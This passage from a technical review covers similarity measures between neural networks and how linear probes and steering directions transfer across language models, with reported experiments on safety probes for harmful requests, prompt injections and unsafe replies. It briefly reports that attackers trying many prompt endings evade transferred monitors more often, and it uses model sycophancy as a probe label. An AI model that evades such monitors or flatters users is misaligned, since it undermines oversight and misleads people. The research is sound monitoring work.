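The canonical correlations are 1 for the shared feature and 0 for the other, so the mean squared correlation is 0.5. Nothing in model Y varies with the second feature, so no map can recover it, and a probe for it has an AUROC of 0.5 on Y. A native probe would also be at chance, so retention would be 0 / 0, which is undefined.

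The problem is how CKA weights features. Under its penalty, a readout's output is proportional to the variance of the feature it reads. Model X's readout for the first feature is 100 times as strong as its readout for the second, and squaring makes that ratio 10,000 to 1. The small-sample bias of plain CKA is not the cause. The variances are exact, so debiasing changes nothing, and the score would easily pass a permutation test.

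Canonical correlation gives both features the same weight, so its value of 0.5 indicates that something is missing but not what. Suppose model Y instead kept the harmfulness feature and had noise of variance 100 in place of the topic. The mean squared canonical correlation would still be 0.5 and CKA would drop to 1 / 10,001, yet the harmfulness probe would transfer perfectly. For the original pair, Procrustes similarity falls between canonical correlation and CKA. The squared distance is 101 + 101 − 2 × 100 = 2 per input, and the similarity is 1 − √(2/101), or 0.86.

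GULP can rate the two models as similar or different, depending on λ. With each model's total variance scaled to 1, the squared distance between them is 2 at λ = 0, about 0.5 at λ = 0.01 and 0.0002 at λ = 1. At λ = 1, model X's readout outputs the second feature divided by 102 and model Y's outputs zero, so their values are nearly equal. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and model X's scores still put every input in the right order. This may partly explain why GULP did badly with logistic regression, although Boix-Adserà and colleagues don't diagnose the failure.

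### Best and worst cases

Two alternatives to the average look as if they should help with a single task. Harvey and colleagues show that the highest and lowest decoding similarity over all targets of length 1 are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

½ (K_XK_Y + K_YK_X)

Neither the best case nor the worst case requires labels. In the example, with the penalty b set to 100, the best case is 1, when the target is the first feature, and the worst case is 0, when the target is the second feature.

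We can learn little about a particular pair of models from the best and worst cases over all targets z. If there are more inputs than coordinates, some target is unrelated to everything in model X, and its decoding similarity is 0. The worst case is therefore 0 or lower for every such pair, including two copies of the same model. One strong shared feature is enough to make the best case high. To learn about harmfulness, we have to use the harmfulness labels as z.

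GULP is also defined as a worst-case measure. Boix-Adserà and colleagues take the largest difference between the two models' predictions over all tasks of bounded size, which would give a guarantee for each task. But their derivation moves the maximum inside an average, so the resulting formula is only an upper bound on the worst case. In the example with λ = 0, the worst task has a squared difference of 1 and the formula gives 2. Harvey and colleagues correctly read the formula as an average. A GULP distance near zero still guarantees close outputs on every task, but if λ is large, the outputs may be close only because both readouts produce values near zero.

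### Does this happen outside toy examples?

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, gradually adjusted random noise to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. As the similarity score rose, they checked how well a linear decoder could read the experimental variables, such as which cue the monkey was following. On one of the five datasets, CKA came close to 1 while the decoder still did worse than on the real recordings. In a simpler version with two components of unequal variance, CKA had to reach a much higher score than Procrustes before the lower-variance component appeared.

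Decoding came 90% of the way from chance to its level on the real data at similarity scores that depended on the measure, ranging from below 0.5 to almost 1 on a single dataset. For Procrustes, the score was about 0.5 on one dataset and 0.8 on another. A rule such as "transfer the probe if similarity exceeds 0.8" would therefore need recalibrating for each measure and each kind of data.

These datasets are close to a worst case because the optimization made whatever changes raised the score fastest, which ordinary training doesn't do. The result shows that high CKA can coexist with a missing property, but not how often this happens in language models. The formulas suggest expecting it for properties that account for little of the variance in the activations, so CKA should be a better guide for properties that account for a lot.

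### Models that behave alike can differ inside

Comparing two models' outputs is easier than comparing their activations, and it might be enough if models that give the same answers also have similar representations. In the final step of a language model, the probability of token y after text x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the last activation and g(y) is a fixed output vector for the token. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that if two models assign exactly the same probabilities, the parts of their last activations that affect the output must match up to an invertible linear map, even if the models have different widths. Under further conditions, certain linear properties hold in all such models or in none, such as whether a linear boundary separates texts for which the model would answer "yes" to a given question from those for which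 it would answer "no".

Separately trained models never produce exactly the same outputs, and the conclusion can fail when their outputs match only approximately. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models' last activations can be far from any linear match even when their outputs are arbitrarily close in KL divergence, the standard measure of difference in language model training.

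The construction begins with a model whose activations form clusters, one around each label's output vector. A second model has the same clusters in a shuffled arrangement, so each label has different neighbors. Both models assign the highest probability to the same label for every input, but they rank the other labels differently. Lengthening the output vectors leaves the activations unchanged but puts nearly all the probability on the top label, so the different rankings barely affect the KL divergence between the models' outputs. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the models' activations stayed around 0.001.

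A similar result appeared in two image classifiers that differed only in their training run. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem for two reasons. The KL divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well without giving nearly the same outputs. Their activations also had only two dimensions for ten classes, which makes the arrangement of neighbors unusually important.

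Comparing the models' logits, the raw scores f(x) · g(y) before they are turned into probabilities, works better. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models' centered logits are close on average, their last activations have a high mean canonical correlation. The paper also gives a guarantee for single tasks. If a linear probe reads a concept from one model, some probe on the other reads it with an error of at most a constant times the squared logit distance. The constant depends on the probe, and is large if expressing the probe's direction as a combination of the output vectors requires large coefficients.

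KL divergence also bounds the logit distance if no probability falls below some floor τ, but the bound has a factor of 4(log τ)²/τ. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so τ is at most 1/128,256 and the factor is at least 70 million.

The same paper trained students to imitate a teacher of the same architecture that classified birds. The teacher's activations also encoded a visible attribute, such as crest color, with 33 possible values. Students trained to minimize KL divergence matched or beat the teacher at naming the birds, but linear probes on their activations predicted the attribute only slightly better than chance. Probes on students trained to match logits came within 17 percentage points of probes on the teacher. Part of the difference between the two kinds of student may come from how well the training worked, since the logit-trained students also ended up closer to the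 teacher in KL divergence.

These results rule out accuracy, or agreement on the most likely answer, as a reliable substitute for comparing activations when predicting transfer. If anything, they strengthen the case for similarity scores, which could hold information about transfer that accuracy lacks. But the results cover only the last activation before the output, and probes often read from middle layers.

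Hidden layers have even more freedom. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyzes networks that compute W₂W₁x, where W₁x is the hidden representation. For any invertible Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ can stretch or shear the hidden representation without changing the output. The hidden layer can also keep or discard information that the task doesn't use. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange one network's hidden representations in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs on the training data. A probe for a property irrelevant to the task could therefore succeed on one network and fail on another that behaves identically.

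They also found that, among all the optimal networks, those with the smallest total squared weights have the same hidden representation up to a rotation. Networks that tolerate random noise in their weights must also use representations that reflect the task, but networks that tolerate noisy inputs need not. Simulations of nonlinear networks were consistent with these results. This is one reason trained networks might resemble each other more than their outputs require.

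### Identical representations, unrelated updates

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a negative result in the other direction: representations can be identical and still leave transfer undetermined. Here transfer means that fine-tuning a model on one task helps it on another. For a single example, the gradient of the output layer is the activation a combined with the error e, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The dot product of the gradients from two examples is

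(a · a′)(e · e′)

Suppose two tasks use the same inputs but separate sets of labels, and each task's predictions are restricted to its own set. The activations are identical, so CKA is 1. The error vectors e and e′ have no nonzero entries in common, so e · e′ is 0 and the two tasks' updates to the output layer are perpendicular. CKA is also 1 when a task is compared with itself, but then the updates align perfectly. The alignment of updates therefore cannot be computed from CKA alone, or from any other score that uses only activations.

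Sweeney demonstrated this on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts that all ended in "The answer is", varying only the words that counted as correct answers, such as yes and no or true and false. The activations before the answer were the same in every version, but how much training on one version helped another varied widely. Activation similarity identified the best version to train on 20% of the time, which is chance, while an estimate of update alignment identified it 67% of the time. On 100 ordinary text domains, where the inputs did differ, activation similarity did as well as the estimate, identifying the best of 24 candidates 46% of the time, against 4% for guessing.

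The theorem rules out predicting fine-tuning gains from activations alone. It doesn't rule out predicting probe transfer, because it compares two tasks on one model, while moving a probe involves one task on two models and doesn't update anything. The theorem is a bigger concern for weak-to-strong training, where the labels do change the student and a score computed only from activations leaves out the supervisor's labels and their errors.

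## Moving a probe through a fitted map between models

The usual procedure for moving a probe with anchors is short:

1. Choose a layer and a token position in each model.
2. Run the same unlabeled texts through both models. Store the source model's activations as the rows of a table A and the target model's as the rows of a table B.
3. Subtract each column's average from its entries.
4. Fit a matrix that relates the two tables.
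5. Use that matrix to turn the source probe's weights w_A into weights w_B of the target's width.
6. Score each new input x with the dot product w_B · x.

Only the last step happens while the target model is in use, so a transferred probe takes no more compute to run than a native one. For a model of width 4,096, Alpman and Altun measured 16 kilobytes of storage and about 0.004 milliseconds per prompt.

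### Fitting the map

The orthogonal Procrustes map is the rotation R that brings the source anchors as close as possible to the target anchors:

minimize ‖B − ARᵀ‖², over all R with RᵀR = I

A singular value decomposition gives the solution, as it did for Procrustes distance:

BᵀA = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ, w_B = R w_A

Suppose the source model places four anchors at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the target model places them a quarter turn away, at (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Then BᵀA has rows (0, −2) and (8, 0), and its singular values are 8 and 2. Setting both singular values to 1 gives R, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is the quarter turn. R maps a probe with weights (1, 0) to one with weights (0, 1), which reads the property from the target model's second coordinate.

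With few anchors, the map covers only part of the space. After centering, 600 anchors span at most 599 dimensions, and the map drops any part of the probe outside them. Alpman and Altun estimated that this lowered the best possible agreement between transferred and native directions by 10% to 30%, depending on the task. The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Going from 600 to 20,000 anchors raised the typical AUROC on their four main tasks only from 0.882 to 0.891.

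A ridge map can also stretch and shear. It minimizes the same mismatch plus a penalty on large entries:

minimize ‖B − AMᵀ‖² + α‖M‖², which gives M = BᵀA(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹

Researchers choose the ridge penalty α by checking the map's fit on held-out anchors. In Alpman and Altun's tests, ridge maps fit held-out anchors better than rotations did, but probes moved through the ridge maps performed worse.

### Probes and steering directions need different rules

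A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior, for example to make its answers more truthful. It has the same form as a probe's weights, and researchers often use one vector for both probing and steering. However, moving a steering direction between models requires a different rule from moving a probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) give both rules in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

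Steering moves a source activation from h to h + δ. The forward map, from source to target, sends these two points to Mh + b and M(h + δ) + b, where M is a matrix and b is a constant offset. The difference is Mδ, so multiplying a source steering direction by M gives the corresponding direction in the target.

A probe has to produce a score from a target activation x. The way to reuse it is to translate x back into the source model's space with a reverse map N and apply the old weights there:

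w_A · (Nx + c) = (Nᵀw_A) · x + constant

The new weights are therefore Nᵀw_A, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the old weights. The constant shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change AUROC.

For example, suppose the target model holds the same two features as the source but doubles the first, so a source activation (p, q) becomes (2p, q). A source probe with weights (1, 1) gives the score p + q. The reverse map halves the first coordinate, so the target probe gets weights (½, 1) and gives the same score. Applying the forward map to the weights would instead give (2, 1) and a score of 4p + q. The forward map is correct for a steering push, however, and turns (1, 1) into (2, 1). With a pure rotation the two rules agree, because the transpose of the reverse rotation is the forward rotation.

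Moving a probe with the wrong rule can make it useless. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma 3 12B, retention was 86% to 91% with the correct rule and between −10% and 17% with the forward map (a negative value means worse than guessing). The same mistake reduced retention much less between Llama and Qwen.

If the reverse map is a ridge map, the rule for probes can be written as

w_B = (BᵀB + αI)⁻¹Bᵀ(A w_A)

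The last factor, A w_A, lists the source probe's scores on the anchors, so the formula is the ridge regression that predicts those scores from the target's activations. Moving a probe through a ridge map is therefore the same calculation as training a target probe on the source probe's scores with the same anchors and penalty. The two methods differ only for other kinds of map.

### Six models and 600 sentences

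Alpman and Altun ran the largest test of rotated probes in November 2026. They tested every ordered pair of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Their standard anchors were 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset unrelated to the probes' tasks. They read activations at the last token of the prompt, 60% of the way through each model, and chose this depth in advance so that searching for good layers couldn't inflate the results.

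The four main tasks were to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, unsafe prompts from safe ones that only sound dangerous (XSTest), true statements from false ones (TruthfulQA), and hard math problems from easy ones. For the harmful requests and the math problems, the two classes were matched in length so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting long prompts. The table gives the retention of transferred mean-difference probes relative to native ones.

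| Task | 12 pairs of Qwen and Gemma models | 18 pairs with Llama or OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| XSTest | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| Math difficulty | 94.6% | 94.4% |

All 18 pairs in the right-hand column combine models from different families, while four of the 12 pairs in the left-hand column combine models from the same family. Retention is nearly the same in both columns, so a shared family doesn't seem to matter much for these tasks, although individual pairs can differ widely even when the typical values are close.

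The type of probe mattered more. On XSTest, transferred mean-difference probes had an AUROC of 0.97 and transferred logistic probes 0.91. On math difficulty, mean-difference probes scored 0.78 and logistic probes 0.70. The low-variance directions that logistic regression relies on correspond less well between models. In all 120 combinations of model pair and task, directions with more variance tended to match better.

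More training data can make transfer worse. Alpman and Altun trained on TruthfulQA a probe that corrected strongly for covariance. When they increased its labeled examples from 30 to 300, its AUROC on the source model rose from 0.83 to 0.89, but its AUROC after transfer fell from 0.72 to 0.62. The extra examples helped the probe use directions specific to the source model.

On one set of prompt injections (text containing instructions meant to hijack a model), a classifier that used only the words scored 0.996 and the transferred probe scored 0.990. The probe did better than text-only classifiers when the test prompts came from a different dataset than the training prompts, scoring 0.85 while two such classifiers scored 0.59 and 0.79.

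A transferred probe can also work well when its direction differs from the native probe's. On math difficulty, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.13 (1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular), yet retention was about 95%. Comparing directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well the transferred probe ranks inputs.

A transferred probe also needs an alarm threshold before it can be deployed. Alpman and Altun chose one that gave 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from another dataset, but at that threshold the transferred probes flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Native probes flagged 27%, so most of the error came from the calibration prompts and not from the transfer. When they set the threshold on safe prompts from XSTest itself, false alarms returned to 5%, and the transferred probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for native probes.

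### Labels saved, and the value of several sources

A transferred probe replaced 57 target labels on math difficulty, 21 on TruthfulQA, 19 on harmful requests and at most 4 on XSTest. These are rough estimates, and another run gave 13 for TruthfulQA and 28 for harmful requests. Adding a few target labels rarely helped. Alpman and Altun trained target probes on up to 16 labels while pulling them towards the transferred direction, but this clearly beat both the transferred probe and a probe trained only on the target labels on just one of the four tasks.

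Combining probes from several source models worked better than using a typical single source. For each target, the mean-difference probes of all models outside its family were rotated into the target's space, scaled to length 1 and averaged. This raised AUROC by 0.006 on XSTest, 0.012 on math difficulty and 0.018 on TruthfulQA. The gains closed 38% to 46% of the gap to native probes, excluding targets where a single source already beat the native probe. Most of the benefit came from adding a second family, and a third added little.

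Averaging also makes it less useful to predict which source will transfer best. The averaged probe did as well as the best single source on two tasks and came within 0.011 AUROC of it on the others, and finding that source would have required target labels. Choosing a source with a perfect similarity score could therefore have improved on averaging by at most about that much. A similarity score could still help an operator who has only one source, or who needs a warning that all of them will fail.

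The choice of anchors mattered when the task's text was unfamiliar. Replacing the SQuAD sentences with an equal number drawn from prose, code, dialogue and ten other languages hardly changed results on the four main tasks, but it raised the mean-difference probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89 on the prompt injections from a different dataset. Using unlabeled text from the task's own domain as anchors raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.81 to 0.86, partly because those anchors shared the test's question-and-answer template.

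### When the label depends on the target model

Sycophancy depends on which model reads the prompt, unlike harmfulness. Alpman and Altun labeled a prompt positive if the target model changed its answer to agree with the user's stated opinion. Native mean-difference probes predicted this with an AUROC of 0.78, and transferred ones with 0.71. For logistic probes, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 with transfer.

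A control experiment tested where the loss came from by running the source probe on the source model and grading it against the target model's labels. This doesn't use the fitted map, so any loss must come from the two models giving in to the user on different prompts. On prompts where the user contradicted both models, native mean-difference probes averaged 0.913. The source probe scored 0.800 against the target model's labels before the rotation and 0.798 after it, so almost the entire loss came from differences between the two models' labels. The models gave the same label on 70% of these prompts, which is not far above chance.

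The explanation fits the other results less well. Logistic probes lost about as much from the rotation as from the labels. Across all 300 test prompts, the rotation seemed to cause most of the mean-difference probes' smaller loss, but the margins of error were wide. The test used four models and only 32 distinct claims.

A better map cannot fix a disagreement about labels, and a similarity score computed from activations could easily miss it. In Bakker and Louizos's study, the probes for correct math solutions that failed on GPT-OSS-20B also had labels that depended on the model's own performance.

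Other failures had less to do with moving the probe. When Alpman and Altun hid injections in documents of about 4,000 tokens, probes trained on short prompts scored 0.72 to 0.76 after transfer, and native probes trained on short prompts scored only 0.77. But when an attacker could try 20 different endings for each prompt, transferred probes caught 50% of the attacks and native probes caught 83%, at a threshold with 1% false alarms.

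Repeated transfer is also risky. Moving a probe through an intermediate model, with fresh anchors for each step, typically kept at least 96% of the above-chance performance of a direct transfer, but the worst chain kept only 47%. Rather than carry one old probe through every upgrade, an operator would probably do better to save the original source model's activations on the anchors and map directly to the newest model.

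### Probes usually keep more than steering directions

Sadeghi and Becker moved probes and steering directions among Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, using one rule for probes and another for steering directions. They fitted ridge maps between the models on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts. They studied two concepts, truthfulness and the sentiment of Yelp reviews, across all six ordered pairs of models, giving 12 cases.

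Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC. Transferred steering directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own mean-difference direction, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each steering intervention so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, which made the steering comparison fair.

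AUROC somewhat understates how much the probes lost. The native probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, and near the top of the scale AUROC falls only slightly even when the classes become much less separated. The probes kept only 65% to 79% of the distance between the classes, measured in standard deviations, though this was still more than steering kept in nine of the 12 cases. Part of the steering loss may also come from the maps, which explained 48% to 70% of the variance in neutral text but only 13% to 47% in the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive under thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance, and they describe the result as a tendency. The 12 cases also involve only three models.

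For a third concept, Sadeghi and Becker trained probes to predict whether a model would fail to answer a trivia question correctly in six attempts. The labels came from each model's own answers, yet transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance performance of native probes. The models agreed fairly well on which questions they failed, and much better than the models in the sycophancy test agreed on the prompts where the user contradicted both. This complicates the lesson from sycophancy, because probes trained on labels that depend on behavior may transfer well if the models happen to behave alike.

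These experiments are also evidence against using mean-difference probes everywhere. In Gemma 3 12B, the native mean-difference probe for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.60, while a probe that partly corrected for covariance reached 0.97. Alpman and Altun's native mean-difference probes scored higher, at 0.84 and 0.91 on TruthfulQA in two Gemma 4 models. The studies differ in model version, prompt format and layer, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Testing a probe first on the model it was trained on would reveal a weak probe and requires no target labels.

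### Stitching two models together

Model stitching runs the early layers of one model, maps the result into another model's space and lets the second model's later layers finish the computation. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained maps for this purpose and reused them to move probes. They trained a map "up" from a smaller model to a larger one and a map "down" at the same time. For matching activations a and b, the loss is

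‖up(a) − b‖² + ‖down(b) − a‖² + α‖down(up(a)) − a‖² + α‖up(down(b)) − b‖²

The terms with α penalize the maps when applying one and then the other doesn't return the original representation. Sadeghi and Becker fit the forward and reverse maps separately, so their maps need not be inverses of each other.

Chen and colleagues used every token of 180,000 web texts as an anchor and worked only with pairs of models from the same family. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and matched it to the layer of the larger model that scored highest on SVCCA, a variant of canonical correlation. This is a modest practical use of a similarity score, although they didn't examine how much worse other layers would do.

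A probe trained on Pythia-70M was moved to Pythia-160M by mapping the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space. Its average accuracy over eight text classification datasets was close to that of a probe trained directly on the larger model. Other transferred probes read at most 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many rarely active features. These probes beat random features on most datasets but did poorly on tasks about programming code and language identification. Retraining them on the same features in the larger model restored their accuracy, so the useful features had transferred even where the probes' original weights no longer suited them.

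Steering results in the same study show that a single map can transfer some directions much better than others. Chen and colleagues moved directions that make a model reply in a given language from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The transferred direction for German produced German replies 83% of the time, against 85% for the larger model's own direction. For Danish the figures were 14% and 65%, and for Greek 4% and 87%. Directions for languages common in web text transferred better, perhaps because the maps were fitted on few examples of the others. One overall score for this pair of models could not have predicted both the German and Greek results.

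### Mixing layers

The methods so far pair one layer with one layer. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) instead rebuilds each layer of the probe's original model from a weighted mixture of all the new model's layers. A small network chooses the weights separately for each input, so the whole map has to run on every prompt and the probe no longer reduces to one dot product.

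One study tested hallucination probes on trivia questions, using 42 ordered pairs of models from three families. Between models of similar size, mixing layers gave an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.646 for pairing layers at the same relative depth. The scores were 0.693 and 0.664 for probes moved from a larger model to a smaller one, and 0.658 and 0.654 in the opposite direction. Mixing layers helped, but the probes remained weak, and the gain nearly vanished when moving from a smaller model to a larger one, a common direction for an upgrade.

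### Is only the end of the network compatible?

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, mapped the final hidden states of one model into another model's space, then applied that model's existing classifier or output layer to them. Most of their classification tests used embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Across 16 tests, replacing the vectors from a classifier's own model with mapped vectors from another model typically lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, and by 5.8 points at worst. They fitted each map on the task's own training texts, which is easier than fitting it on neutral anchors.

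They also report that linear alignment fails almost entirely in early and middle layers and appears only in the last one or two. This seems to contradict the probe results, since Alpman and Altun worked at 60% of the models' depth and Sadeghi and Becker at 44%. The most likely explanation is that generating text through another model's output layer requires a good match in many directions at once, while a probe needs the map to preserve only one. A map that explains a small part of the variance can therefore still transfer a probe, as it did for truthfulness.

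Gorbett and Jana found that stronger models supplied better activations. With activations mapped from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B's output layer answered 68% of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 70% for Qwen on its own. With activations mapped from Llama, Qwen's output layer scored 48%, compared with 58% for Llama on its own. This would favor moving an old readout to a stronger new model, but Sudakov and colleagues' hallucination probes scored higher when moved in the opposite direction. The two tests measure different things, and absolute scores also depend on how good the original probe was.

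Gorbett and Jana found a predictor of the quality of generated text that needs no activations. Across 34 pairs of models, the share of tokens that the two models' tokenizers split identically had a correlation of 0.90 with output quality. Probes may depend less on tokenizers than generation does, but tokenizer overlap is easy to compute and should be one of the simple baselines that a similarity score has to beat.

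## Moving a probe through distances to shared examples

Every map in the previous section had to be fitted to a particular pair of models. Relative representations avoid this by describing each input by its similarities to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. This works for any model that has processed the anchors, whatever its width, so a probe trained on one model's descriptions can be applied directly to another's. Because the method fits nothing to the target model, successful transfer is fairly direct evidence that both models arrange inputs in compatible ways.

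### Similarities as coordinates

The method comes from Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. They choose k anchors a₁, …, aₖ and replace an input's activation h(x) with a list of k cosines:

r(x) = ( cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(aₖ)) )

A linear probe on this list has one weight per anchor.

Suppose a model with two coordinates places an input at (3, 4) and three anchors at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (4, 3). The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by both lengths, so the three cosines are 3/5, 4/5 and 24/25, and r(x) = (0.6, 0.8, 0.96). A second model rotates all four points by a quarter turn, which puts the input at (−4, 3) and the anchors at (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−3, 4). The rotation doesn't change the dot products or the lengths, so r(x) is again (0.6, 0.8, 0.96). A probe with weights (1, −1, 0) applied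 to r(x) gives −0.2 on both models.

Doubling every activation or adding a coordinate that is always zero leaves the cosines unchanged, but shifting every activation changes them. For example, adding (5, 0) to all of the first model's activations would change the list to (0.89, 0.96, 0.99). Shifts can do harm in language models, although Moschella and colleagues argue that they do little because neural networks commonly center their activations. When Alpman and Altun tested a single-layer version on prompt injections from an unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC was 0.43 with raw activations and 0.61 after they subtracted each model's average activation.

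An early test used two published sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, which share about 20,000 words. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01. Converting the vectors with 300 random anchors raised it to 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other set was then usually the same word.

Moschella and colleagues also used similarity to predict accuracy. They trained about 2,000 networks to classify the nodes of a graph and compared each network's relative representations with those of one good reference network. The networks most similar to the reference tended to be the most accurate. During training, similarity and accuracy had a mean correlation of 0.955, excluding networks that never reached 50% accuracy. Similarity can thus predict, without labels, how well a network does its own task, which is different from predicting how well a probe will transfer between two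 networks.

### Combining all the layers

Bakker and Louizos used relative representations to move probes that monitor a language model's behavior. They join an input's activations from every layer into one long vector g(x), do the same for each anchor, and record the angles between them:

Rⱼ(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(aⱼ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aⱼ)‖) )

For the example input above, the angles would be 0.93, 0.64 and 0.28 radians. In Llama-3.1-8B, g(x) has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, but the probe receives only one angle per anchor.

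Joining the layers removes the need to match layers between models, but it didn't clearly improve accuracy. Compared with all-layer probes, probes that read a single layer, chosen on the source models, did equally well on one safety dataset, slightly worse on another and slightly better on mathematics.

The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer, so layers with large activations count most. Those layers can differ between models. When Alpman and Altun first scaled each layer to length 1, the typical AUROC of transferred probes rose from 0.712 to 0.735. Their rotated probes still did much better, beating the unscaled method by 0.108 with logistic probes and by 0.190 with mean-difference probes.

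Bakker and Louizos took the anchors in their main tests from each task's own training examples. Transfer therefore needs some of the original texts, but no labels from the target model. An operator who still has those texts may also have their labels.

### Three tasks and what transferred

In the first task, models answered multiple-choice trivia questions from TruthfulQA, SciQ (science) and MMLU (here, general knowledge), and probes read the last token of the prompt. One set of probes predicted which option the model would pick, and another predicted which was correct.

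In the safety task, each model wrote replies to prompts from BeaverTails and from Toxic-chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A separate model, Llama Guard 3, labeled the replies safe or unsafe, and probes predicted these labels from activations on the reply. In the mathematics task, probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether its final answer would be correct.

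The trivia and safety tests used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama models, Mistral-7B and three Qwen models. Several of these solved too few mathematics problems to train a probe, so the mathematics test used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The safety task had 600 anchors, and the other tasks had 300.

Each model was the target in turn. "Average transfer" in the table is the mean AUROC over all source models. For calibrated transfer, Bakker and Louizos tried each source probe on the other source models, where they had labels, and transferred only the best one to the target. The trivia rows are for predicting the correct option.

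| Task | Native, ordinary activations | Native, anchored | Average transfer | Calibrated transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, 2 options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| MMLU, 2 options | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| SciQ, 2 options | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| TruthfulQA, 4 options | 0.855 | 0.841 | 0.735 | 0.769 |
| MMLU, 4 options | 0.934 | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.943 |
| SciQ, 4 options | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
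| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Mathematics | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Anchored probes did about as well as ordinary ones on the model they were trained on, so reducing an input to a few hundred angles lost little. Calibrated transfer retained 99.1% of the native anchored probes' above-chance AUROC for the option the model would pick, 90.7% for the correct option, 85.0% for safety and 88.1% for mathematics. The transferred mathematics probes did no worse than an ordinary native probe.

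The 99.1% is the least informative of these figures because those probes read the model one token before it answers, when its choice is so easy to detect that native probes are almost perfect. The BeaverTails figure is unreliable because unsafe replies were rare, at 2.0% to 12.2% depending on the model. Each test set had 200 prompts, so some included only about four unsafe replies.

AUROC also understates how much worse transferred probes do on safety. At a 10% false-positive rate, native anchored probes caught 82% of unsafe BeaverTails replies, while transferred probes caught 64%. On Toxic-chat, native probes caught 66% and transferred probes 53%.

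Transfer depended on the anchors. The raw probes that Bakker and Louizos copied between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B averaged 0.480 on trivia and 0.497 on safety, while anchored probes averaged 0.940 on trivia between the same models. Individual results for the copied probes varied widely around chance. In one direction, SciQ probes scored 0.196, so they usually ranked the options backwards. Copied probes did somewhat better in a side experiment where each model judged the safety of its own reply by choosing A or B, scoring 0.639 against 0.843 for anchored probes.

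### Accurate models receive probes better

Most of the trivia losses came from one target, Llama-3.2-3B. On two-option TruthfulQA, probes from all five other models failed on it, with an average AUROC of 0.464. It was also the least accurate of the six models on those questions, at 55.8%. Ranking the six by accuracy gave the same order as ranking them by how well probes from the other models worked on them.

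Across all 36 combinations of target and trivia dataset, the rank correlation between accuracy and incoming transfer was 0.976. Pooling the datasets probably inflates this figure, because an easy dataset raises both accuracy and transfer, but that can't explain the perfect ordering within TruthfulQA.

A test on three Llama models of very different sizes shows the same pattern. It used a larger pool of MMLU questions, and the values are AUROCs for predicting the correct option:

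| Source model | Target 1B | Target 8B | Target 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The probe from the 1B model did much better on the 70B model than on the model it came from, and nearly matched the 70B model's own probe. The 70B model's probe performed at chance on the 1B model. Bakker and Louizos suggest that probes from large models may use finer distinctions that the 1B model lacks or encodes differently.

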